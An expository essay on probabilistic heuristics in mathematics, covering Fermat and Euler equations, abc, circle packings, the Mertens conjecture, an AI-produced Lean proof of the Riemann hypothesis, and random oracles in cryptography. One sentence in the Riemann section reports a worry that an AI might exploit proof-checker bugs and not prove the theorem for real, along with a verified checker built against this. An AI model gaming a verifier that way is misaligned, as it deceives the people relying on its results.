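The last step is to add this up over all z. For n = 2, every z contributes the same amount, so the total is infinite. For n = 3, the terms are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum also grows without limit, though very slowly. For n = 4, the terms are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, and larger exponents give even smaller sums. Terence Tao (2012), in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, reaches the same results by asking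 how likely it is that a, b and a + b are all nth powers.

The constant depends on how thinly the nth powers are spread. It is about 0.39 for n = 2, 0.29 for n = 3 and 0.23 for n = 4. For n = 2, the count predicts about 39 right-angled triangles with whole-number sides and a longest side of at most 100, and there are 52. For all n ≥ 4 combined, it predicts about 0.2 solutions, mostly from z below 10. Once someone has checked z up to 1,000, the expected number of remaining solutions is about 0.0002. This reasoning made it very likely that the theorem held for n ≥ 4, long before Wiles proved it.

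The count should include only solutions without a common factor. Otherwise it wrongly predicts finitely many solutions to a^4 + b^4 = c^5. One solution is 17^4 + 34^4 = 17^5, and multiplying every term by the twentieth power of any whole number greater than 1 gives another. Solutions with a common factor are therefore not independent, because products of powers are powers. Henri Darmon and Andrew Granville proved in 1995 that the equation has only finitely many solutions without a common factor, as the count predicts.

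### Why cubes are different

For n = 3, the expected number of solutions with z up to Z is about 0.29 · ln Z, which is about four solutions up to a million and one more each time the range grows thirtyfold. There are none, as Leonhard Euler argued in the eighteenth century. A search up to a million would not have settled the question, because the heuristic gives about a 2% chance of finding nothing in that range.

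The equation has algebraic structure that the count leaves out. Dividing by z³ turns it into X³ + Y³ = 1, where X and Y are fractions. This equation defines an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve on which known solutions generate others. A straight line meets the curve in three points (counting a point of tangency twice and including points at infinity). If two of the three have fractions as coordinates, so does the third, because the three roots of a cubic equation with fractional coefficients add up to a fraction.

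The related curve X³ + Y³ = 9 shows what this can do. It contains the point (2, 1), since 8 + 1 = 9. The tangent there meets the curve again at (20/7, −17/7), which means that 20³ − 17³ = 9 · 7³. Drawing more lines eventually gives another solution in positive numbers,

415280564497³ + 676702467503³ = 9 · 348671682660³,

and the process never stops. On Fermat's own curve it never gets started. The only obvious solutions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and a point at infinity. The line through any two of these passes through the third, and the tangent at each one meets the curve nowhere else. Euler's method rules out any further solution by showing that it would lead to a smaller one, then to one smaller than that, and so on for ever, which is impossible in whole numbers.

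A cubic of this kind therefore has either an infinite family of solutions or few, if any. Tao notes that the heuristic predicts a logarithmic number of solutions for a typical cubic, but in reality some cubics have most of the solutions and others have only finitely many. The predicted count could be about right on average but wrong for nearly every individual cubic.

The case n = 3 is also borderline, because any correction that made solutions even slightly rarer as z grew, say by a factor of z^(−0.01), would make the infinite total finite. A correction could reverse the prediction for n = 4 only if it made solutions more common by a factor that grows about as fast as z. An overlooked relation can do that, as the example with a common factor shows.

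### Euler's sum-of-powers conjecture

In 1769 Euler conjectured that it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Three cubes can add up to another cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, and he thought that fourth powers would need at least four terms and fifth powers at least five.

A counterexample needs n − 1 numbers below z whose nth powers sum to z^n. The number of ways to choose these numbers is proportional to z^(n−1), and each choice works with a probability of roughly 1/z^n. The expected number of counterexamples for each z is therefore a constant times 1/z, as for Fermat's equation with cubes. The heuristic predicts infinitely many counterexamples for every n, spread very thinly.

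For n = 3 Euler's conjecture is the same as Fermat's last theorem for cubes, so the prediction fails. For fifth powers it is correct that counterexamples exist: L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found one by computer in 1966,

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

Noam Elkies found the first for fourth powers two decades later, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4.

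The constant for fourth powers is about 0.10, so the heuristic predicts about 1.3 solutions with z up to 422,481, which is where the smallest solution occurs. Lander and Parkin found a solution for fifth powers at z = 144, although the predicted number up to that point is only about 0.12. For sixth powers the constant is about 0.005. At that rate z must grow by a factor of more than 10^80 for each additional predicted solution, so no search could test the prediction by failing to find one.

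Elkies found an elliptic curve inside the equation for fourth powers, so he did not have to search blindly. One solution on that curve generates infinitely many others. The same kind of structure leaves Fermat's cubic with no solutions, so knowing that a problem has algebraic structure isn't enough to decide whether to raise or lower the estimate.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture covers a great many equations at once. It concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Their radical is the product of the different primes that divide any of them. For 3 + 125 = 128, the radical is 3 · 5 · 2 = 30, which is unusually small compared with 128. According to the conjecture, for any ε > 0, c exceeds the radical raised to the power 1 + ε in only finitely many cases.

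Tao's heuristic argument for it is another count. Consider numbers of size about N, and suppose that the radicals of a, b and c are at most N^α, N^β and N^γ, with α + β + γ less than 1. There are at most N^(α+β+γ) ways to choose the three radicals. Very few numbers up to N share any given radical, fewer than any fixed power of N once N is large, so the number of candidates for a, b and c is hardly greater. For each candidate, the chance that a + b happens to equal c is about 1/N. The expected number of exceptions of this size is therefore about

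N^(α+β+γ−1),

which shrinks as N grows. Adding it up for N = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on gives a finite total.

The argument relies on addition and multiplication being independent, meaning that the prime factors of a and b give no information about those of a + b, except that they are different primes. This is not quite true. For every k ≥ 1, 3^(2^k) − 1 is divisible by 2^(k+2), so the sum 1 + (3^(2^k) − 1) = 3^(2^k) has a radical well below c. The first three such sums are 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 6560 = 6561, with radicals 6, 30 and 1,230. *abc triples* (Martin and Miao, 2016) catalogues infinite families of sums with this property. But in this family the ratio of c to the radical grows only about as fast as the number of digits in c, and the ε in the conjecture allows for that.

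Tao sees no structure like the cubic's in the general equation a + b = c, but warns that a much less obvious correlation could exist. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes how the claimed proof has divided mathematicians.

### Circle packings

A much less obvious correlation did exist in a problem about touching circles. Start with three circles that touch one another. Exactly two other circles touch all three. Draw them, and keep filling each gap with the circle that touches its three neighbours. The result is an Apollonian circle packing, after Apollonius of Perga. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for an outer circle that encloses the rest. René Descartes found that the curvatures of four mutually touching circles satisfy

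(a + b + c + d)² = 2(a² + b² + c² + d²).

If b, c and d are fixed, this is a quadratic equation for a, and its two solutions add up to 2(b + c + d). The circle with curvature a can therefore be swapped for one with curvature 2(b + c + d) − a. If the first four curvatures are integers, all the later ones are too. For example, starting from −3, 5, 8, 8, the swaps give 45, 21 and 12, and then larger and larger numbers.

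Elena Fuchs proved in 2010 that remainders on division by 24 restrict which whole numbers can appear as curvatures in a packing. If the curvatures have no factor common to all of them, they leave only six or eight of the 24 possible remainders. In the packing that starts from −3, 5, 8, 8, the allowed remainders are 0, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 21. The local-global conjecture was that every large enough whole number with an allowed remainder appears.

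Counting strongly supported this. The number of circles with curvature up to N grows like N^1.31, but there are only N whole numbers up to N, so the average number of circles per allowed number grows like N^0.31. If the curvatures fell independently on the allowed numbers, the chance of missing a given number would shrink so fast as the numbers grew that only finitely many would be missed. Computer searches supported the same conclusion. Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich then proved that the missing numbers make up a vanishing share of the allowed ones.

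*The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* (Haag, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) proved that many packings are missing infinitely many allowed numbers. Summer Haag and Clyde Kertzer were students on a summer project at the University of Colorado Boulder, supervised by Katherine Stange and James Rickards. Nobody meant to test the conjecture. Stange told CU Boulder (2023) that the project had no very definite goal beyond collecting data and looking for patterns.

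Quanta Magazine's *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023) describes the computation. Haag plotted which pairs of curvatures occur together in some packing, using white pixels for pairs that do and black for pairs that don't. She made about 120 plots, one for each combination of remainders. With 1,000 numbers along each side, they looked as expected, white with black specks among the small numbers. When she increased this to 10,000, one plot had regular rows and columns of black specks that did not thin out. Rickards at first suspected a bug in his code, but within half a day he accepted that the pattern was real. A curvature of the form 8n², with n not divisible by 3, never shares a packing with one of the form 24m². Below 1,000 there are only eight numbers of the first form and six of the second.

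### How reciprocity excludes whole families

The packing from −3, 5, 8, 8 contains no square numbers. The proof uses a symbol from nineteenth-century number theory, written (a/b), which is +1 or −1 when a and b have no common factor. If b is an odd prime, the symbol is +1 when a leaves the same remainder as some square on division by b, and −1 otherwise. For other b, it is the product of the values for the prime factors of b.

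If a circle has curvature n, the curvatures of the circles touching it all leave the same remainder, when divided by n, as a square times one fixed number. The symbol (c/n) is therefore the same for every touching circle whose curvature c shares no factor with n, and this common value is the sign of the circle of curvature n. For example, the circle of curvature 5 touches circles of curvature 8, 12 and 53, which leave remainders 3, 2 and 3 when divided by 5. Squares leave 0, 1 or 4, so the sign of this circle is −1.

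Suppose two circles touch and their curvatures a and b have no common factor. Their signs are (b/a) and (a/b). The law of quadratic reciprocity, which Carl Friedrich Gauss published a proof of in 1801, makes these signs equal for the curvatures in this packing. Chains of such touching pairs connect any two circles, so all the circles have the same sign, which is −1 in this packing. But a circle whose curvature is a square, m², would have the sign (c/m²) = (c/m)² = +1, so no such circle can exist. This is why 36, 144 and 324 never appear, even though their remainders are allowed.

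The same reasoning excludes all numbers of the form 6n² from this packing. Haag and colleagues sort packings into 14 types and find obstructions of this kind in 12 of them. In some types, a related law for fourth powers excludes families such as the numbers n⁴, of which there are only 1,000 up to 10¹².

### Why the evidence misled people

In the packing from −3, 5, 8, 8, about 2.5 billion numbers up to 10^10 have an allowed remainder. Reciprocity excludes families containing about 37,000 of them. Haag and colleagues found another 676 missing numbers outside these families, the largest of which is 3,122,880. Up to that point the two kinds of missing number are about equally common, so the excluded families are easy to mistake for some of the scattered exceptions expected among small numbers. Near 10^10, only about one allowed number in 135,000 is missing. By the rule of three, someone testing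 random allowed numbers of that size would need about 400,000 for a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

The packings people tested most were also a poor guide to the others. Kontorovich told Quanta Magazine that people believed the conjecture mostly because the two or three best-studied packings fitted it so well. Two familiar packings, one bounded by parallel lines and one that starts from −1, 2, 2, 3, belong to the only two types without a known obstruction. In the second, only 61 allowed numbers up to 10^10 are missing. The conjecture may well be true for both packings.

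Mathematicians had also looked for obstructions in a larger group of symmetries of Descartes's equation, which includes the swaps that generate a packing and is easier to study. The reciprocity obstruction does not exist for the larger group, so finding no obstruction there did not rule one out for the packings. As with Maier's theorem on primes in short intervals, the ingredients were old, but nobody had put them together. Peter Sarnak, whose early observations helped inspire the conjecture, told Quanta Magazine that once you see the argument, "you just say 'Aha! Of course!'"

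Haag and colleagues now conjecture that only finitely many numbers are missing outside the excluded families. They again support this with a count and a computation, but the computation now covers three packings of each type, with limits between 10^10 and 10^12. The remaining missing numbers are multiples of 5 more often than the independent model predicts, which they tentatively attribute to another effect of remainders. The model is therefore still not quite right, but the new conjecture could still be true.

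*The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) extends the disproof to a wider class of packings, though Kontorovich has proved the conjecture for packings of spheres, a three-dimensional analogue. Other conjectures rest on similar evidence. Zaremba's conjecture, which concerns the size of the numbers needed to write fractions as continued fractions, is also known to hold in almost all cases, and Quanta Magazine reports that confidence in it has dropped.

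### Class groups

The Cohen–Lenstra heuristics have needed similar repairs. They concern class groups, finite groups that measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in number systems larger than the whole numbers. In 1983 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed that these behave like random groups, with each group appearing less often the more symmetries it has. Cohen and Jacques Martinet later generalised the idea. Malle (2009), in *On the distribution of class groups of number fields*, reported computations that contradict the predictions for a prime p when the base number system contains pth roots of unity (numbers other than 1 whose pth power is 1). Bartel and Lenstra (2018), in *On class groups of random number fields*, then disproved the general form in two other ways. For one class of number systems, a theorem forces a quantity that should vary at random to take the same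 value in all cases but one. For another, the heuristics predict that a certain number is not divisible by 3 in 84.02% of cases, but the true figure is 99.14%. Each of these systems contains a smaller one that determines this number. Under the usual ordering by size, the same few small systems recur in a fixed share of all cases, so the cases are far from independent. Bartel and Lenstra's corrected conjecture uses a different ordering. Most of the predictions remain unproved, according to *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics* (2026), although Alexander Smith has settled the part concerning the prime 2 for quadratic fields.

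## The Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture

For circle packings, the counting argument and the computer searches agreed, and both were wrong. In the case of the Mertens conjecture, every number that anyone had checked fitted the conjecture, but a simple heuristic argument suggested it was false, and it was later disproved. The same heuristic argument supports the Riemann hypothesis.

### Prime factors as coin tosses

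The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if the square of some prime divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = +1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The running total is

M(x) = μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(x).

The first ten values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1.

About 61% of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor, and each of these adds +1 or −1 to M(x). If the number of prime factors of one number is unrelated to that of the next, these contributions behave like fair coin tosses. Arnaud Denjoy argued this way in 1931. The sum of N tosses has variance N, so the typical size of M(x) should be about √(0.61x), or 0.78√x.

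M(x) should therefore grow roughly like √x. It should also sometimes exceed any fixed multiple of √x, because the largest excursions of such a sum grow like √x · √(ln ln x).

The values of μ aren't independent coin tosses. If a and b have no common factor, then μ(ab) = μ(a)μ(b), so μ(2) and μ(3) determine μ(6). In 1944 Aurel Wintner built this relation into the model by tossing a coin for each prime and multiplying the results. He proved that the first prediction still holds in this model, and Adam Harper proved much later that the second does too. The model is still inaccurate, because μ is actually −1 at every prime.

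### Why the first prediction is the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and it also equals the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. Turning the product upside down gives

1/ζ(s) = (1 − 2^(−s))(1 − 3^(−s))(1 − 5^(−s)) … = Σ μ(n)/n^s,

because multiplying out the brackets picks every set of different primes once, with a minus sign for each prime. Rewriting the sum in terms of the running total gives

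1/ζ(s) = s ∫₁^∞ M(x)/x^(s+1) dx.

This holds when the real part of s is greater than 1. Suppose that M(x) = O(x^(1/2+ε)), meaning that for every ε > 0, |M(x)| stays below some constant times x^(1/2+ε). Then the integral converges whenever the real part of s exceeds 1/2, so 1/ζ(s) is finite there and ζ(s) cannot be zero. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros of ζ are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. Since none lie to the right of the line, they must all lie on it, as Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. J. E. Littlewood proved the converse in 1912, so the first coin-toss prediction and the Riemann hypothesis are equivalent.

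A single zero with real part 0.6 would make M(x) reach about x^0.6 again and again. At 10^16 that is 40 times √x.

The coin-toss argument uses almost nothing specific to the whole numbers, which is a reason to distrust it. In 2006 Harold Diamond, Hugh Montgomery and Ulrike Vorhauer constructed an artificial set of "primes" whose products are spaced almost as evenly as the whole numbers, but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. The argument applies equally well to their system, where it wrongly predicts that the hypothesis holds. They chose their primes to make the hypothesis fail, and anyone who trusts the argument for the ordinary primes is assuming that those primes have no similar hidden arrangement.

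Structure can also make the total smaller than coin tosses would. Over a finite number system with q elements, the values of μ for all polynomials of a given degree n ≥ 2 with leading coefficient 1 add up to zero. Coin tosses would typically give a total of about √(q^n) in size.

### The Mertens conjecture

In 1897, Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to 10,000 and judged it "highly probable" that |M(x)| never exceeds √x (Martin, Mossinghoff and Trudgian, *Fake Mu's*, 2023). This bound would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but it contradicts the second coin-toss prediction.

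The evidence for the conjecture kept growing. In 2016 Greg Hurst computed M(x) for every x up to 10^16. Beyond the first few hundred numbers, |M(x)| never exceeds 0.571√x in that range.

| x | M(x) | Typical size for coin tosses | Mertens's limit, √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | −23 | 78 | 100 |
| 10^8 | 1,928 | 7,800 | 10,000 |
| 10^12 | 62,366 | 780,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^16 | −3,195,437 | 78,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

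Taken literally, the coin-toss model fits M(x) poorly. A sum of coin tosses would lie outside Mertens's limit about a fifth of the time, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying inside it from 1,000 to 10^16. A statistician would be right to reject the model on these figures, because M(x) does fluctuate much less than coin tosses do, but this doesn't show that M(x) stays within the limit forever.

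The failure of a similar conjecture had already given reason for caution. Around 1900 Robert von Sterneck extended the table and proposed that |M(x)| stays below half of √x once x is greater than 200. His later calculations went up to 5 million without an exception, but Gerhard Neubauer found one in 1963. The smallest exception is near 7.7 billion.

Martin and colleagues give a formula that explains both the small fluctuations and the exceptions. If the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero is repeated, then

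M(x)/√x ≈ Σ x^(iγ) / (ρ ζ′(ρ)),

where the sum runs over the zeros ρ = 1/2 + iγ, and ζ′ is the derivative of ζ. Each zero and its mirror image at 1/2 − iγ together contribute a wave that rises and falls as ln x increases. The slowest wave has γ ≈ 14.13 and swings between about −0.18 and 0.18. The next swings between about −0.08 and 0.08. Mertens's limit is 1, so a violation requires a great many waves to peak together.

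The slowest wave repeats each time ln x increases by 2π/14.13, or about 0.44. Between 1 and 10^16, ln x increases by only about 37, so Hurst's 10^16 values cover about 83 of its cycles. That is a small sample for detecting a rare alignment of dozens of waves.

The sizes of all the waves add up to infinity, so if their frequencies are unrelated, enough waves will line up at some point for their sum to exceed any limit. This is again a presumption of independence, now applied to the zeros instead of the values of μ. A. E. Ingham made it precise in 1942 by proving that if M(x)/√x is bounded above or bounded below, then infinitely many exact integer relations hold among the heights γ of the zeros, such as twice one height plus another equalling a third. Mertens's conjecture implies such a bound, so anyone who believed it now also had to believe in infinitely many of these relations, though nobody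 knew of any reason for them.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985. They calculated the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places and used a then-recent algorithm for finding approximate integer relations to search for a point where 70 of the most important waves nearly coincide. From this they proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for some values of x and falls below −1.009 for others.

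They gave no explicit counterexample. In 1987 János Pintz showed that one exists below e^(3.21 × 10^64), a number with more than 10^64 digits. Later work lowered this bound considerably, but it is still too large for a search to reach.

The disproof confirms only part of the second prediction, because it shows that |M(x)|/√x sometimes exceeds 1.06, while the prediction was that it would eventually exceed every fixed number. The predicted rate of growth has also changed. Steve Gonek used the distribution of the zeros to conjecture that the largest values of |M(x)|/√x grow like (ln ln ln x)^(5/4), far slower than the √(ln ln x) growth for coin tosses. The simple model correctly predicted that |M(x)| would exceed Mertens's limit, but it predicted that this would happen too soon.

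### Two more patterns that do not last

In 1919 George Pólya studied a similar sum that includes every positive whole number. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors each time. Its running total up to x is L(x). Martin and colleagues report that Pólya computed L(x) up to about x = 1,500 and found that it was never positive after x = 1. He noted that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if L(x) eventually stopped changing sign. The claim that L(x) is never positive for x ≥ 2 became known as Pólya's conjecture.

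A running total of fair coin tosses has about a 2% chance of never going positive over a stretch that long. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that L(x) changes sign infinitely often, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that the first counterexample is 906,150,257. A running total of fair coin tosses has about a one in 38,000 chance of taking that long to go positive.

The data therefore pointed to something real. The series for λ is

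Σ λ(n)/n^s = ζ(2s)/ζ(s),

and ζ(2s) becomes infinite at s = 1/2. This adds a constant to the formula for L(x)/√x that is missing from the one for M(x)/√x. The constant is 1/ζ(1/2) ≈ −0.685, so L(x) fluctuates around −0.685√x instead of around zero. At 906 million this centre is about −20,600, and the waves have to overcome all of it before L(x) can be positive. They barely manage it: L(x) reaches only 829 in that stretch before turning negative again.

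The comparison of the prime count with the logarithmic integral, ∫ dt/ln t, is similar. In tables of primes, the count is always lower than the integral, and nobody has found an exception below 10^19. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference between the two changes sign infinitely often. The first sign change anyone has located is near 1.4 × 10^316.

Squares of primes cause the shortage, as they cause Chebyshev's bias. The integral approximates a count in which each square of a prime adds a half, so the number of primes alone should fall short by about half the number of primes below √x. At 10^18 this predicts a shortage of 25.4 million, close to the actual 22 million. Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated that the integral exceeds the number of primes for 99.99997% of values of x, measured on a logarithmic scale.

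Numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis looked as consistent as the evidence for these false conjectures. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, and all of them were on the line. Counting successes gave no reason to trust the Riemann hypothesis over the Mertens conjecture, but the coin-toss argument supported the Riemann hypothesis and opposed the Mertens conjecture. The argument helped less with Pólya's sum, where it correctly predicted positive values but did not indicate how rare they would be.

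### The proof of November 2026

By October 2026, an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function have real part below some fixed number less than 1. This bounds M(x) by x^θ for some θ < 1, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give a bound of nearly √x. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through the proof.

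A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This proof came in a much less readable form. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and no comments.

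The checking took about two days. Andrew Sutherland at MIT was the first outsider to compile the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the final theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo, including one that covered 1.48 million declarations.

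To check that Alpöge had proved the right statement, volunteers also wrote the hypothesis in a separate file, using only Lean's standard library of mathematics, and two tools found that it exactly matched the statement Alpöge had proved. The organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

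Running several checkers also relies on a presumption of independence. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that the Lean community recommends using several in the hope that a bug in one checker will be absent from another. Earlier in 2026, AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It accepted Alpöge's proof, so the case for correctness does not depend only on different programs having different bugs.

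### Towards a version people can read

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the one on the Riemann hypothesis last. Alpöge had written that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

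Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that in the first attempts to shorten the code, volunteers could automatically remove only about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also learned that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines and another, meant for human readers, has about 300,000. Rubinstein's checks of the shorter edition finished the next day without an error. Jay estimates that the shorter edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics, but this estimate comes from scaling down the figure of 250,000 pages, so it is not very reliable.

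*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in fourteen components. Alpöge's method derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used for curves over finite number systems. The hard part is proving that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below an upper bound throughout a series of ever more distant ranges. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sums above the bound, so there is none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none lie to the left either.

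With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that aims to explain this in classical terms. It reduces the key bound to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge about the proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre.

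There may also be a human proof. A 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford had examined it for months and found it promising, but that many number theorists are waiting for further checks because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed.

### Certainty and reasons

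Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Lean proof "doesn't answer it at all". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that gives people insight. By that definition the Lean code is not a proof, but the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

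For many purposes, only the truth of the Riemann hypothesis matters. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone can follow the proof's 17 million lines. The coin-toss argument, however convincing, could not have established them.

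But code that nobody can explain is little help with related questions. Alpöge's theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader families to which mathematicians extend the hypothesis. He expects the method to work for at least some of them, but others can't yet easily judge whether it will. The coin-toss argument immediately gives a prediction for these families, and it shows that the prediction would fail if some relation made the signs reinforce one another. The artificial primes show that such a relation can exist.

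### Estimating without factoring

The Alignment Research Center's example of a mechanistic estimate uses the Liouville function. Michael Winer, who wrote the example, describes the aim as breaking a large object into pieces that "can't conspire against you". The count of numbers up to 2^30 with an even number of prime factors is (2^30 + L(2^30))/2, where L is Pólya's sum.

If the signs are unrelated, L(2^30) is about 0, with a typical error of √(2^30) = 32,768. This gives an estimate of 2^29 = 536,870,912 numbers, give or take about 16,000, without factoring any of them. As a fraction of 2^30, the estimate is one half, with an error of about 0.0015 percentage points.

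Sampling is far less accurate than the heuristic. Estimating the fraction by factoring N randomly chosen numbers gives a typical error of 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 numbers and 0.05 percentage points for a million. Matching the heuristic's accuracy takes about 2^30 samples, as many as there are numbers in the full set.

The constant in Pólya's problem improves the estimate. It puts L(2^30) at about −0.685 × 32,768 ≈ −22,400, which lowers the count by 11,200. At 10^9, the same method predicts about −21,700 and the true total is −25,216, so the constant removes most of the error.

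A less complete argument would have made the estimate worse. Every perfect square has an even number of prime factors, and there are 32,768 squares up to 2^30. An estimator given only this fact would count each square as +1 and every other number as 0, raising its estimate of L(2^30) from 0 to +32,768. The fact is correct, but it moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because the other numbers sum to less than −32,768 and L(2^30) is therefore negative.

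The coin-toss presumption gives 0 for the average of λ over the perfect squares, but the true average is 1. Someone who factored five squares would immediately suspect this, whereas a mechanistic estimator would need to be given the fact that squaring a number doubles how many times each prime appears in its factorization.

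## Hash functions treated as random and problems believed hard

The Möbius function looks like a series of coin tosses, although a simple rule fixes every value. Cryptographers design hash functions to have the same property. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, turns any file into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file produces a string that looks unrelated to the first. The function is public and always gives the same output for the same input. Cryptographers nevertheless prove systems secure by treating the outputs as random, even though attackers have a strong incentive to find ways in which they are not.

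### What the random-oracle heuristic buys

In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) turned this habit into a method. They imagine a random oracle, a public device that answers each new question with random bits and gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. A protocol's designer first proves it secure when everyone, including attackers, can question the oracle, and then replaces the oracle with a real hash function. The proof doesn't cover this last step, which Bellare and Rogaway call heuristic.

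Digital signatures show how treating a hash function as random can help prove security. Suppose that anyone can compute a function f, but only the holder of a secret key can undo it. The holder could sign a message x by publishing f⁻¹(x), and anyone could check the signature by applying f. But a forger could pick any string y, compute x = f(y), and present y as a valid signature on x, although x would be gibberish. If the holder signs the hash H(x) instead, a forger who starts from y has to find a message x with H(x) = f(y). When H returns random strings of k bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−k. Bellare and Rogaway show that in the random-oracle model no other forgery is feasible either, unless someone can undo f without the key.

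Encryption becomes much more efficient. One earlier method with a security proof applied f once for every bit of the message. If f works on 2,048-bit numbers, a 1,000-bit message turns into about two million bits. Bellare and Rogaway pick a random r, publish f(r), and use the oracle's answer to r to mask the whole message. This applies f once and encrypts the same message in 3,048 bits.

Protocols whose security proofs treat a hash function as random have been widely used for decades. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argue in *The random oracle model* that there is no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice because its proof needs a random oracle. They also describe several protocols that were redesigned to avoid random oracles and had weaknesses the originals lacked.

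Some hash functions have turned out not to behave like random ones, though. MD5 reads its input in blocks, so someone who knows only the hash and length of a secret message can compute the hash of certain longer messages that begin with that message. A random oracle would not allow this. Bellare and Rogaway already advised against using MD5 unmodified and suggested repairs such as truncating its output. SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so if it were random, finding two inputs with the same output would take about 2^80 attempts. In 2017, researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam did it with about 2^63, roughly 100,000 times fewer. Designers can respond to such failures by switching to a better hash function.

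### Schemes built to fail

Switching to a different hash function does not always make a scheme secure. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

The simplest case involves a single hash function h with a 256-bit output. Any secure signature scheme can be modified so that, before signing a message m, the signer queries the oracle on m and publishes the secret key if the answer equals h(m). A random oracle gives that answer with probability 2^−256, so the signer practically never publishes the key. If h replaces the oracle, the answer always matches, and the key is published with the first signature.

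To defeat all hash functions at once, the scheme lets the attacker supply h. It treats each message as a program, runs the program on the message itself, and publishes the key if the result equals the oracle's answer to that message. Nobody can write such a program for a random oracle, because copying the oracle's answer into the program changes the message and therefore the oracle's answer. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can send that function's code. Running the program could take the signer a long time, so Canetti and colleagues have the attacker attach a short proof of the result, which the signer can check quickly. The proof uses a method of Silvio Micali's.

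The attack works because a real hash function has a short description, whereas a random function has none. Almost any cryptographic scheme can be altered to allow this attack without becoming less secure in the model that treats the hash function as random.

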